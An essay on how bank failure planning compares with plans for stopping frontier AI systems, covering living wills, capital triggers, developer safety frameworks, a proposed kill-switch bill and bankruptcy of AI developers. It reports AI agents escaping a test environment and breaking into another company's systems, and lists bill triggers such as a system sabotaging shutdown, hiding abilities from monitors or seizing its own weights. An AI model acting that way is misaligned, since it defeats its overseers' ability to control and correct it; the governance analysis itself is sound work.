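# Where the analogy between bank failure planning and AI shutdown planning breaks down

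## How bank failure plans and AI shutdown plans work, and why they are compared

A living will, which regulators call a resolution plan, is a plan for a bank's failure written while the bank is still healthy. The nickname comes from the document in which patients state in advance which medical treatments doctors should give or withhold. The plan is meant to let a very large bank fail without dragging down its customers and other banks, and without a public bailout. Governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union made these plans part of banking regulation after the financial crisis of 2007–08.

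Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, may face a situation similar in some ways to a bank failure. A developer might have to stop training a model that turns out to be dangerous, withdraw a model that people rely on, or close its frontier work, possibly within days. A few researchers have looked to bank regulation for ideas about how to prepare. How much they can borrow depends on what the bank plans do.

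### What a large bank files, and with whom

When an ordinary company goes bankrupt, a court can take months to sort out who gets paid, and few outsiders suffer from the wait. A bank is different because its debts include its customers' deposits. If a court freezes the accounts, households cannot pay rent, firms cannot pay wages, and depositors at other banks start to wonder whether to withdraw their money. Smith (2026), the Bank of England's executive director for resolution, writes in *Planning to fail* that governments in 2008 saw no alternative to rescuing failing banks with public money. Before the crisis, the UK had no special regime for resolving failing banks. In the United States, the insurer American International Group (AIG) alone received $182.3 billion, according to Reuters' *Banks post 'living wills' showing how they would avoid U.S. bailout*, because officials feared that its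 contracts on bad mortgages would bring down the financial system.

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. According to the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), the law requires large banking groups and certain other firms to periodically send a resolution plan to the Federal Reserve and to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. The plan has a public and a confidential part, and must describe a strategy for the company's "rapid and orderly resolution" if it fails or falls into serious distress. The largest and most complex groups file every other year. Other large groups file every three years, some in a shortened form.

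Reuters reported that AIG's plan for an emergency was to liquidate its non-insurance units under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code, hand its life insurance business to state receivers, and split off or reorganise other insurance units. Prudential, another insurer required to file a plan, was still collecting information about its agreements with affiliates and outside suppliers. Nobody can take a company apart quickly without knowing which parts depend on which. In principle, the government can break up a bank if regulators find its plan unworkable. When Reuters wrote, in late 2015, regulators had faulted more than a dozen banks for over-optimistic or implausible plans but had not begun to break up any of them.

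In Europe, banks and public authorities divide the planning. Under the EU's Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive of 2014, each bank writes a recovery plan for restoring its own finances under severe stress while still in business. A resolution authority, the public body with legal power to take over a failing bank, writes the resolution plan using information from the bank. The UK keeps the same division, with the Bank of England as resolution authority. Since 2019 the biggest UK banks have also had to assess and publish how ready they are for resolution, under the Bank of England's Resolvability Assessment Framework. They have to show that they would have enough money, that business could continue during the restructuring, and that they could communicate and coordinate with everyone involved. In the US, by contrast, the company writes the plan for its own failure, known as a living will.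 Anyone who wants to copy the idea for AI has to decide whether the company, the state or both should write the plan.

### From the first warning to Monday morning

The sequence starts well before a collapse. A European bank's recovery plan lists indicators that the bank watches continuously, such as capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first), ready cash, profits and loan quality. Each indicator has a level at which managers must escalate the matter and decide whether to act, though they don't have to take any particular measure.

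The bank's recovery options include issuing new shares, selling a subsidiary, holding back dividends and lending less. Its own board chooses among them, and if the choice works, customers may never hear about it. Smith adds that the prospect of resolution is useful at this stage, since a board that expects to lose control has a reason to raise money from investors while it still can.

If recovery is too slow, outsiders take over from the board. As a bank nears insolvency, its creditors pull their money out, so it runs out of cash as well as capital; the Risk.net article *Bridge to nowhere* treats this as the problem that regulators of the biggest banks have struggled with since 2008. A public body must then make an official finding. In the EU and the UK, the test is whether the bank is "failing or likely to fail", with no private solution in sight. Because the test includes "likely", the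 authority can step in while there is still something left to save. In the UK, the Bank of England must also judge that using its special powers, rather than an ordinary insolvency, serves the public interest. The United States has a separate route: the FDIC takes over the insured bank, while the living will covers the parent company and assumes ordinary bankruptcy.

Authorities prefer to take over a failing bank during a weekend, when markets are closed. On Friday 10 March 2023, for example, the Bank of England announced that it intended to put the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank into insolvency, and by Monday morning HSBC had bought the firm for £1. Smith says her staff prepared the insolvency and the sale in parallel, and she concludes that a modern bank run can leave authorities only days to act.

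What happens to a failed bank depends largely on its size. Under the UK policy in force since January 2026, firms with more than £40 billion in assets should expect a bail-in, in which the Bank of England writes down the firm's debts or turns them into shares so that investors carry the loss. For firms between £25 billion and £40 billion, the Bank chooses between a bail-in and a transfer to a private buyer, or to a temporary state-run "bridge bank" if no buyer appears. A smaller firm will probably go through a modified insolvency that pays protected depositors first. Creditors left worse off than they would have been in insolvency can claim compensation.

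Resolution aims to have a failing bank open on Monday. Smith says explicitly that it exists to preserve the bank's critical functions (services, such as payments, whose sudden loss would harm people outside the firm), not to prevent failure. The UK's deposit insurance covers up to £120,000 per person, but a customer who makes regular payments from an account needs it to work on Monday, and an insurance payout some days later is a poor substitute. Repairing whatever ruined the bank comes afterwards and can take years.

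Real failures do not always follow this order. In March 2023, the Swiss authorities set aside the bail-in that officials in several countries had been preparing for Credit Suisse and arranged a sale to UBS instead. Smith says the episode showed that the Bank of England was ready for a cross-border failure. One can discount her view somewhat because she runs the function she is assessing, and a sceptic would point out that the authorities did not use the prepared strategy for one of the largest banks ever to need it.

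### What stopping means for an AI developer

An AI developer's closest equivalent to a recovery plan is its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI a Preparedness Framework. According to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), all three companies promise to test their models for dangerous capabilities during development and, if they find any, to add safeguards that reduce the risk. The level of ability that triggers these safeguards is called a capability threshold, and it serves roughly the same purpose as a capital indicator in a bank. Companies began to publish such policies in September 2023. Sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety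 Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The survey found twelve published policies.

A framework of this kind covers a company that still controls itself. AI shutdown planning has far fewer equivalents for the later stages of a bank's failure (the official finding, the takeover, the protected services). "Stopping" an AI system can also mean several different acts, which is easy to miss when people talk of a kill switch.

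Anthropic and OpenAI submitted proposals for stopping dangerous AI systems in October 2026, after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to recommend further safeguards for the most powerful systems. The Russian technology site iXBT compared the proposals in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). Anthropic would let the state's attorney general ask a court to suspend a model's deployment, internal use or further development once an independent review had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI would require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them. It rejects the idea of a single switch because the right response might be to halt a training run, isolate one AI agent, cut off its tools or network access, or suspend a whole service.

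Halting a training run stops the process that is still changing a model's weights, the stored numbers that make up the model. The public doesn't notice, because the products people use run on earlier models. The developer keeps a saved copy of the unfinished weights and can resume training from it later. It loses time, and also money if it has no other use for the expensive chips.

Internal use is harder to see from outside. Developers use new models for their own research and coding before releasing them. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, points out that these internal deployments often involve the most capable versions and are among the least governed, because product regulation mostly starts to apply at release. A company could therefore withdraw a model from every customer but keep using it internally, and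 the withdrawal would not reduce the risk from that use.

Withdrawal, or stopping public service, is the act that hurts outsiders. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Claims Journal, 2026). The press called this a shutdown, though the word better fits ending a model, or the developer's frontier work, with no date for resuming. The AI counterpart of a bank's critical functions is a service that customers cannot easily replace when it is withdrawn. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which applies the UK's operational resilience rules to AI, describes firms that cannot stop using an AI system, even though it is safe and well documented, because they have built it into a service they must keep running and have no substitute. It recommends that each firm map those dependencies, decide how much degradation it can tolerate and check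 that its fallback would work. All of this work falls on the customer, whereas a bank's plan puts much of it on the bank.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own machines, and OpenAI acknowledges in its submission that the developer cannot always switch those copies off. OpenAI would therefore divide the duty to stop among developers, computing providers and the companies that deploy models, based on what each controls.

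Bank resolution deals with one firm at a time, while many calls for an AI pause concern the whole field. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the leading companies find a coordinated way to slow or temporarily halt development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of rival laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). *A frontier AI company should shut down* instead proposes that any one company close and announce that it does not know how to make the technology safe.

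Leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories have been privately rehearsing their response to an AI system that disrupts banking, telecommunications or power, according to Axios reporting relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company runs such exercises. Banks rehearse too, and Smith credits rehearsals with much of what went right in 2023. Unlike the laboratories' exercises, bank rehearsals involve the authorities who would take charge, and the largest UK banks must publish information about how prepared they are.

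### What AI researchers have borrowed from banking

Some comparisons between banks and AI companies are about financial failure. Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* (2025) describes a company so central to the AI economy that its troubles could put other firms and investors at significant risk. If OpenAI ran out of cash, a living will like those banks prepare might help a good deal, without any need for an analogy. But most of the research that draws on banking is about a company that is solvent and still dangerous.

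Supervision is the most developed idea borrowed from bank regulation. Bank supervisors read internal documents, interview staff at every level, look at new products before launch and demand changes when something worries them. In his post *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes giving AI supervisors the same access and discretion. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors could then start with informal advice and go on to delay a release, order modifications or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills grants that they may go soft on companies that could hire them at much higher salaries, that they may use their discretion arbitrarily, and that the secrets they hold would attract hackers. In the article behind the post, *Regulatory Supervision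 of Frontier AI Developers*, he accepts supervision only where no other kind of regulation could do the job, and thinks frontier AI is such a case. His supervisor could order a stop, but a living will would have to cover what the developer should have ready for the day after.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also draws on finance, arguing that rules should apply to the company and not to the model. Its example of a model-based rule is California's SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released a first version of o1, which gained much of its ability from extra computation when answering. It also released o1-mini, a smaller model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and that the bill would almost certainly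 not have covered. A company's spending changes more slowly than its models do, so Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a trigger such as $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They think AI is more like banking than like drugs. A drug seldom becomes riskier because of something the firm does after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. If they are right, this helps the case for living wills, since a living will also covers a whole company.

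Mehta goes furthest. The model there is Basel III, the international standards for bank safety that followed the 2008 crisis, and the idea taken over is that a bank with riskier assets must hold more capital. For AI the "capital" becomes testing, auditing and operational restrictions, and the amount depends on three scores. One of them, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

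ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach into other systems and users. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the field. A model with A = 0.8 and R = 0.5 scores 0.4C. If its reach were only 0.01, it would score 0.008C. Mehta therefore sets a minimum R for very capable models, because otherwise a powerful model in a sealed test environment would look harmless until someone connected it to other systems. The second score counts hours of expert attack-testing, weighted by the tester's independence and access. A hundred hours by a fully independent tester count as 100 with full access to the model and 20 through a public interface. The third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Mehta calls the access weights illustrative, and the paper contains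 no experiments, so the scores are proposals that nobody has yet shown to track danger.

In a table that pairs six Basel III mechanisms with AI equivalents, Mehta also matches living wills with "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plans". These are advance commitments for safely interrupting or retiring a dangerous model, and they would reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. According to the same entry, Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite replaced its earlier commitments to pause with roadmaps and risk reports, which increases the need for a formal equivalent of a resolution plan. The paper takes the comparison little further, and the five products that Mehta's scheme would deliver include playbooks for escalating an incident but no resolution plan. Other borrowings from financial regulation are less closely related to shutdown planning. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites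 the special rules for globally important banks, including the requirement that they be resolvable, to support duties that grow with an AI company's importance. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a testing body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street brokers.

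Mehta acknowledges several limits to the banking comparison. An AI model's capability does not appear on a balance sheet that an auditor can check. No market continuously reprices an AI laboratory's risk as lenders reprice a bank's. AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last years, so AI supervisors have less time to think. No central bank can provide emergency support if the safeguards fail. These objections concern buffers and scores, though most would also apply to living wills. Three further differences are more directly relevant to shutdown plans.

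The first difference is timing. A bank's plans prepare for it to run out of money, but the danger from an AI developer may grow as its models improve and sell, so the time to stop could come when the company is richest.

The second is about the kind of harm. A bank's losses are financial, and resolution works by deciding who bears them. An AI system may cause physical harm, and Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance and capital requirements depend on somebody being able to pay for the damage afterwards.

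Third, other banks usually want a failing bank's resolution to go smoothly because a panic could spread to them, whereas an AI developer that pauses may lose customers and its lead to rivals.

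## Laws and company policies: what sets each kind of plan in motion

If bank plans and AI plans prepare for different events, their triggers should differ too. A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that starts a plan or forces a decision about it. Lawmakers, regulators and companies have published most of these triggers, so readers can compare them directly.

### How falling capital closes a bank

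American law is the most mechanical. Since the early 1990s it has sorted insured banks into five categories by capital, under a system called prompt corrective action. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* defines the system's purpose as resolving banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the deposit insurance fund. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a chapter of the agency's enforcement manual, lists the capital thresholds.

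Three of the ratios divide capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a government bond. The common equity ratio counts mostly ordinary shares and retained profits, the tier 1 ratio adds some permanent preferred shares, and the total capital ratio adds weaker forms of capital such as certain long-term debts. The leverage ratio divides tier 1 capital by total assets, with no weighting for risk.

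| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | |

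To hold one of the top two categories, a bank must pass every test for that category.

An undercapitalised bank must stop paying dividends at once, and it generally has 45 days to send regulators a plan for restoring its capital. Until they accept the plan, the bank cannot let its assets grow, and it needs permission to buy another company, open a branch or start a new line of business. Any company that controls the bank has to guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets, until the bank has been adequately capitalised on average for four quarters in a row. If the bank becomes significantly undercapitalised, regulators must take at least one of several measures, such as making it sell new shares, shrink, end its riskiest activities or replace its directors.

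A bank enters the bottom category, and faces a series of deadlines, when its tangible equity falls to a critical level. Tangible equity is roughly the owners' money, excluding items such as goodwill that nobody could sell in a crisis. Congress let regulators set the critical level anywhere from 2% of assets to 65% of the minimum leverage ratio (2.6% when the minimum is 4%), and they chose 2%. Sixty days after reaching that level, a bank must stop paying its subordinated debt, which ranks behind what it owes to other creditors. Within 90 days, its regulator must appoint a receiver to wind it up or a conservator to run it, or document why another action would better serve the law's purpose. That alternative lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator justifies it again. If the bank's tangible equity still averages at or below the critical level in the quarter beginning 270 days after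 it reached that level, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank is visibly recovering and the heads of two agencies certify it as viable.

A bank with 2% tangible equity still owns more than it owes, at least on paper. The law closes it at that point because a bank with almost nothing left to lose has a strong incentive to gamble, and the insurance fund would cover the losses.

European law leaves more to judgment. Under the European Union's *Resolution* rules, which form Title IV of the 2014 directive, a bank counts as "failing or likely to fail" in any of four circumstances:

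- It breaches the conditions of its licence, or soon will, badly enough to justify losing the licence, for instance because losses have eaten up much of its capital.
- Its assets are worth less than its debts, or soon will be.
- It cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or soon will be unable to.
- It needs extraordinary public support, with exceptions for some temporary help to solvent banks.

No single indicator automatically establishes that a bank is failing or likely to fail. Even after making that finding, the authority must rule out a private solution and find resolution necessary in the public interest before resolution can begin. The European Parliament's *Early intervention measures, conditions for resolution and funding of resolution action (BRRD3)* (2026) describes an amending directive that came into force in May 2026 and that member states must write into national law by May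 2028. One of its changes, according to the law firm Ashurst, is that a bank may count as failing or likely to fail if it takes precautionary state support and then fails to submit a remediation plan.

The indicators in a European recovery plan work earlier. EU guidance requires banks to track four kinds: capital, ready cash, profits and loan quality. It also expects them to track market signals, such as their share price or the cost of insuring their debt against default, and economic signals, such as a downgrade of their country's credit rating, unless they can explain why these do not apply. All six kinds concern the bank's finances or things likely to damage them.

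Conduct can trigger some bank rules. American regulators can treat an adequately capitalised bank as undercapitalised if they find it in an unsafe or unsound condition, though they cannot use this power to move a bank into the critical category. US law also makes a money laundering conviction a ground for appointing a receiver, however much capital the bank has. The European test's reference to licence conditions is broad enough to cover misconduct that has not yet lost the bank money.

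In practice, misconduct often still activates the triggers by damaging a bank's finances. In February 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV, a Latvian bank, of institutionalised money laundering. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and within two weeks the European Central Bank found the bank failing or likely to fail because it was running out of cash. Banks depend on depositors leaving their money in, so a scandal can quickly become a funding crisis. An AI developer whose model proves alarmingly good at hacking faces no comparable run and may even gain customers.

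### What developers have promised

AI developers set their own triggers in their safety frameworks, as thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For example, a model is High in biology if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Google DeepMind's framework defines Critical Capability Levels, such as a model giving attackers enough help with cyberattacks to cause severe additional harm. One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns automated research and development.

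A bank gets into trouble as a number falls, but under these documents a developer gets into trouble as its product improves. A bank's accountants can compute 2% of assets, while a developer's testers have to judge whether their model provides "meaningful help", and it is unclear whether anyone can measure that reliably.

The frameworks' consequences are also much looser than a 90-day deadline. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, compares the stopping clauses. OpenAI's is the firmest. At a Critical threshold, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Google DeepMind responds to unacceptable risk by withholding a model from release, which no longer helps once the model is out. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment "as needed" in two of three scenarios, which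 differ in what its competitors are doing. According to Perez, none of the three provides for a model that is already running.

The word "halt" may also not mean that all development stops. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its model Astra, it paused the internal activities that did not meet stronger security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but it continued development. One could defend this, because the clause is meant to bring about safeguards and the company was adding them. But OpenAI decided for itself whether its response was enough, a decision that a regulator would make for a bank.

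### Proposed laws that would order a stop

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would give that decision to a public official. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it had not become law by early October. It would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices, and companies that sell access to such systems and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use would be exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year.

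Revenue decides only whether a company is big enough for the bill to apply. The trigger itself is a "covered incident", which can be any of the following, provided it happens outside testing:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
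- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down entirely. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would consider a graduated scheme for credible risks, starting with slowing the system or disabling one ability. The scheme could also include moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which is the closest the bill comes to a bank plan's focus on critical functions.

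Once the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary can issue an emergency order proportionate to it. The company must then preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), notify users and confirm that it has complied, which the department verifies. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can then go to a federal appeals court. Ordinary violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day.

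OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lieu said the incident showed the need for mandatory safeguards, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). But the bill's exclusion of "red-teaming or other structured testing" might cover the incident, because it began in a structured test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so one can argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the open internet. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing penalties of $20 million a day would certainly argue that an evaluation still counts as structured testing when it goes wrong. The printed text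 of the bill is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so the drafters were probably thinking of harmless laboratory misbehaviour.

The emergency power also requires that a covered incident has already happened. A developer's tests showing that its unreleased model could disable a power grid would not count as one. The bill's definitions also seem to leave out powerful models that a company uses only internally.

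Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government act earlier, though its thresholds are higher. Politico obtained the details, which *Truthout* relayed in its October 2026 article *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The government could block a model's release or continued operation if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators under the Commerce Department would determine whether these conditions were met. Only that department could bring a case, and only federal judges in the District of Columbia could order the halt.

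Truthout describes the scheme as lax and points out that AI companies might pay the evaluators' salaries. Anthropic calls it a set of sensible policies that it has advocated since June. Both thresholds in Anthropic's draft are far higher than the Kill Switch Act's ten deaths or $100 million, but comparing the numbers is a bit misleading because the Act's figures are for harm done and the draft's are for harm expected. Under the draft, the department could go to court before anybody had died. It would have to persuade a judge that a disaster was imminent, and the company would usually know far more about the model than the government's lawyers.

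### Two imaginary companies

It helps to apply the rules for each kind of company to the other. Suppose an AI developer's revenue rises from $2 billion to $6 billion in a year. It still loses $3 billion because computing power is expensive, but investors buy $10 billion of new shares. If it began the year with $20 billion in assets and $4 billion in debts, it ends with $27 billion in assets and the same debts, so its equity rises from 80% to 85% of assets. During the same year, its newest model becomes able to break into well-defended computer systems without human help.

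Prompt corrective action applies only to insured banks, but if regulators extended it to this company, they would find no fault with the company. The company would not trigger the European test either, because its assets exceed its debts, it can pay its bills, it needs no public support, and it has no licence to lose. A recovery-plan indicator for profitability might give a warning, but only because of the $3 billion loss, and the warning would fade as sales grew. Under OpenAI's framework, however, the new model would be Critical.

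A bank with $100 billion in assets and $8 billion in tangible equity that lost $6.2 billion on commercial property would have $1.8 billion of equity left against $93.8 billion of assets, or 1.9%. Its regulator would then have 90 days to put it into receivership or justify doing something else. None of the AI triggers would apply, because the bank has trained no model and no AI system caused the loss, even though the loss is more than 60 times the Kill Switch Act's damage threshold.

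Suppose an AI agent had caused the bank's failure by approving loans that nobody intended to make. The bill could then apply, but the shutdown order would go to the developer selling the underlying model, because the bank doesn't sell access to it. Banking law would still govern the bank's failure. Neither set of rules would require the two authorities to coordinate, even if the shutdown order took away a system that the bank's receiver needed.

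The example overstates the gap in one respect. If governments licensed AI developers, as supervision proposals like Wills's imply, a rule modelled on the European licence test could be triggered for the thriving developer, since breaching safety conditions would put its licence at risk. The financial thresholds would not help here, but the same type of legal rule could use a different condition.

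### Forty instruments, seven with binding duties

The Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft are only proposals, and existing law doesn't go as far. Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and company policies. He counted an instrument as having a binding stop requirement if it gave a public authority power to order a halt, made a private party carry out a halt, or required the system to include the ability to halt. Only seven qualified: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

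Some of these seven rules do little to address concerns about frontier models. The California law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. China's 2023 measures are mainly about stopping illegal content. Three of the seven (the EU's, Vietnam's and one of Korea's) provide a way to stop a system in operation, and only the EU's has a binding provision aimed at general-purpose models. Under that provision, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

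Who decides that a trigger has been met also varies. The EU Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend it when they have reason to think it is dangerous, but they depend on the provider's instructions to know what to look for. Perez finds only two triggers in the collection that are based on risk and do not rely on the regulated company's own judgment. In Korea, any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Vietnam's authorities can suspend older systems during a transitional period if they find a risk of serious harm.

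None of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume. Coordination is hard because several companies usually run different parts of an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to other tools, the server running the agent, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Cutting off the model does not cancel an order the agent has already placed, and shutting down one server may not stop the agent from starting again on another. No instrument in force provides for stopping an agent at several of these places together. The EU Act requires companies to notify each other in sequence, but doesn't require any of them to confirm that the system has stopped.

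The nearest rule in force on preservation is a Chinese one, which requires providers of human-like chatbots to keep the records when they stop a service because of a major security threat. The Kill Switch Act would go further by requiring that weights and telemetry be saved. Perez finds no rule on resumption. Access to two of Anthropic's models returned in stages after the June 2026 export-control order against them, but no statute had required that it be restored.

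Bank law has much better developed rules on how such measures end. The parent company's guarantee of an undercapitalised bank ends once the bank has been adequately capitalised for four quarters, a test that anyone can read in advance. When a European authority suspends a failing bank's payments, the suspension expires by midnight at the end of the next business day, and the authority must publish its terms. These are small rules, but an AI company would presumably find it easier to comply with a stop order if it knew how the order could end.

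Perez does not claim that his collection is exhaustive, and someone else might count differently, particularly in a case like California's. His separate analysis of past incidents is a useful check on how much could be achieved with better laws. Two language models from different laboratories classified 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and he settled disagreements in the more sensitive cases. No stop occurred in 972 of the incidents. In 632 of these, a stop had been possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and the technology was missing in the other 126.

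For physical harms the balance reverses, with authority the missing element in only 20% of 64 cases. For the most autonomous systems the figure is 14% of 35 cases. Perez acknowledges that the overall total depends heavily on the choice to code harms from things like deepfakes as gaps in the law. The figures for physical harms and autonomous systems come from small groups, but they matter most for a dangerous frontier model. They suggest that a well-drafted trigger could be activated when no working mechanism exists to act on it.

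### Banks that stop while they can still pay

Under the 2% rule, regulators can close a bank that is still solvent on paper. British rules also make some banks prepare to leave the business voluntarily. The usual contrast, in which banks plan for insolvency and AI developers plan for danger, therefore oversimplifies what banks plan for.

Since October 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has required smaller banks and building societies to plan for a solvent exit. In a solvent exit, a firm stops taking deposits while it can still pay everyone in full, and repays its existing deposits or transfers them to another bank. Each firm writes an analysis in ordinary times that covers the steps it would take, the signs that it might need to exit, the obstacles, the cost and who would decide. If an exit becomes a reasonable prospect, the firm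 writes a detailed execution plan. The rules don't cover the biggest banks, though the regulator expects them to be able to wind down any large trading business in an orderly way. The Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's other main financial regulator, publishes wind-down guidance for firms such as investment managers and payment companies.

Withdrawing an AI model resembles a solvent exit more than a resolution weekend. The company still has money and controls itself, and its main task is to move its customers elsewhere before the service ends. An AI developer could copy the two-stage arrangement almost unchanged, keeping a short analysis at all times and writing a full plan once withdrawal looks likely.

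The analogy gets weaker when it comes to the reasons for stopping. A bank considers a solvent exit because it is losing money, can't raise capital or sees no future in its market, and it watches for signs of these problems. Regulators want it to leave early because it would otherwise probably fail later. A profitable bank with plenty of capital would never use its plan. Banks therefore plan for stopping while solvent, but not for stopping because a product has become too capable, and no British rule requires them to consider giving up their best-selling business at its peak.

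### When the developer runs out of money

Frontier AI developers could realistically run out of money too, because they spend enormous sums and depend on investors to keep funding them. No AI law in Perez's survey was designed for this, and the bank rules don't apply, so in the United States a failed developer would go through ordinary bankruptcy.

The bankruptcy filing creates an estate, a pool of the company's property held for the benefit of creditors. The model weights would be part of it, probably protected as trade secrets. In a Chapter 11 reorganisation, the existing managers usually stay in charge and can ask the court for permission to sell assets. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee sells them. Both managers and trustees must get as much value as possible for the creditors, which usually means selling to the highest credible bidder. Lenders may also have taken the weights as security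 for a loan, which would give them first claim on the proceeds.

Model weights are awkward to sell in bankruptcy. They lose value quickly as competitors release better models, so creditors would want a fast sale, which would leave little time to examine buyers. Weights are also easy to copy, so each bidder who inspects them adds to the risk of a leak. Guarding them takes money that a bankrupt company is short of. A buyer would not automatically have to keep the developer's safety framework, because it is the developer's own policy. Export controls and national security reviews could block some foreign buyers but might not stop a careless domestic one.

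Bankruptcy law has some tools for protecting outsiders. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the court appointed an ombudsman to examine how a sale would affect customers' privacy. The data went to a non-profit run by the company's founder, which promised to keep the existing privacy policies. But that procedure exists because the bankruptcy code has a provision for personal data, and the code has no equivalent for dangerous AI capabilities.

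Public safety law also continues to apply to a bankrupt company. The automatic freeze on lawsuits has an exception for governments using their regulatory powers. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a trustee could not abandon a site contaminated with toxic waste oil in violation of state laws meant to protect public health from identified hazards. Similarly, a court might stop a trustee from leaving a dangerous model on an unguarded server, but this would depend on a law that identifies the model as a hazard, as New Jersey's laws did for waste oil. The survey of forty instruments suggests that most places have no such law for model weights.

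The Kill Switch Act would fill little of this gap. Its duty to preserve weights begins only after an emergency order, which requires a covered incident, and a developer could run out of money without ever having had one. The bill also covers only companies that earned $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, so a developer that had lost its customers could fall outside the bill while still holding every copy of the model.

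## Measurements: whether danger rises with commercial success, and whether it can be read in time

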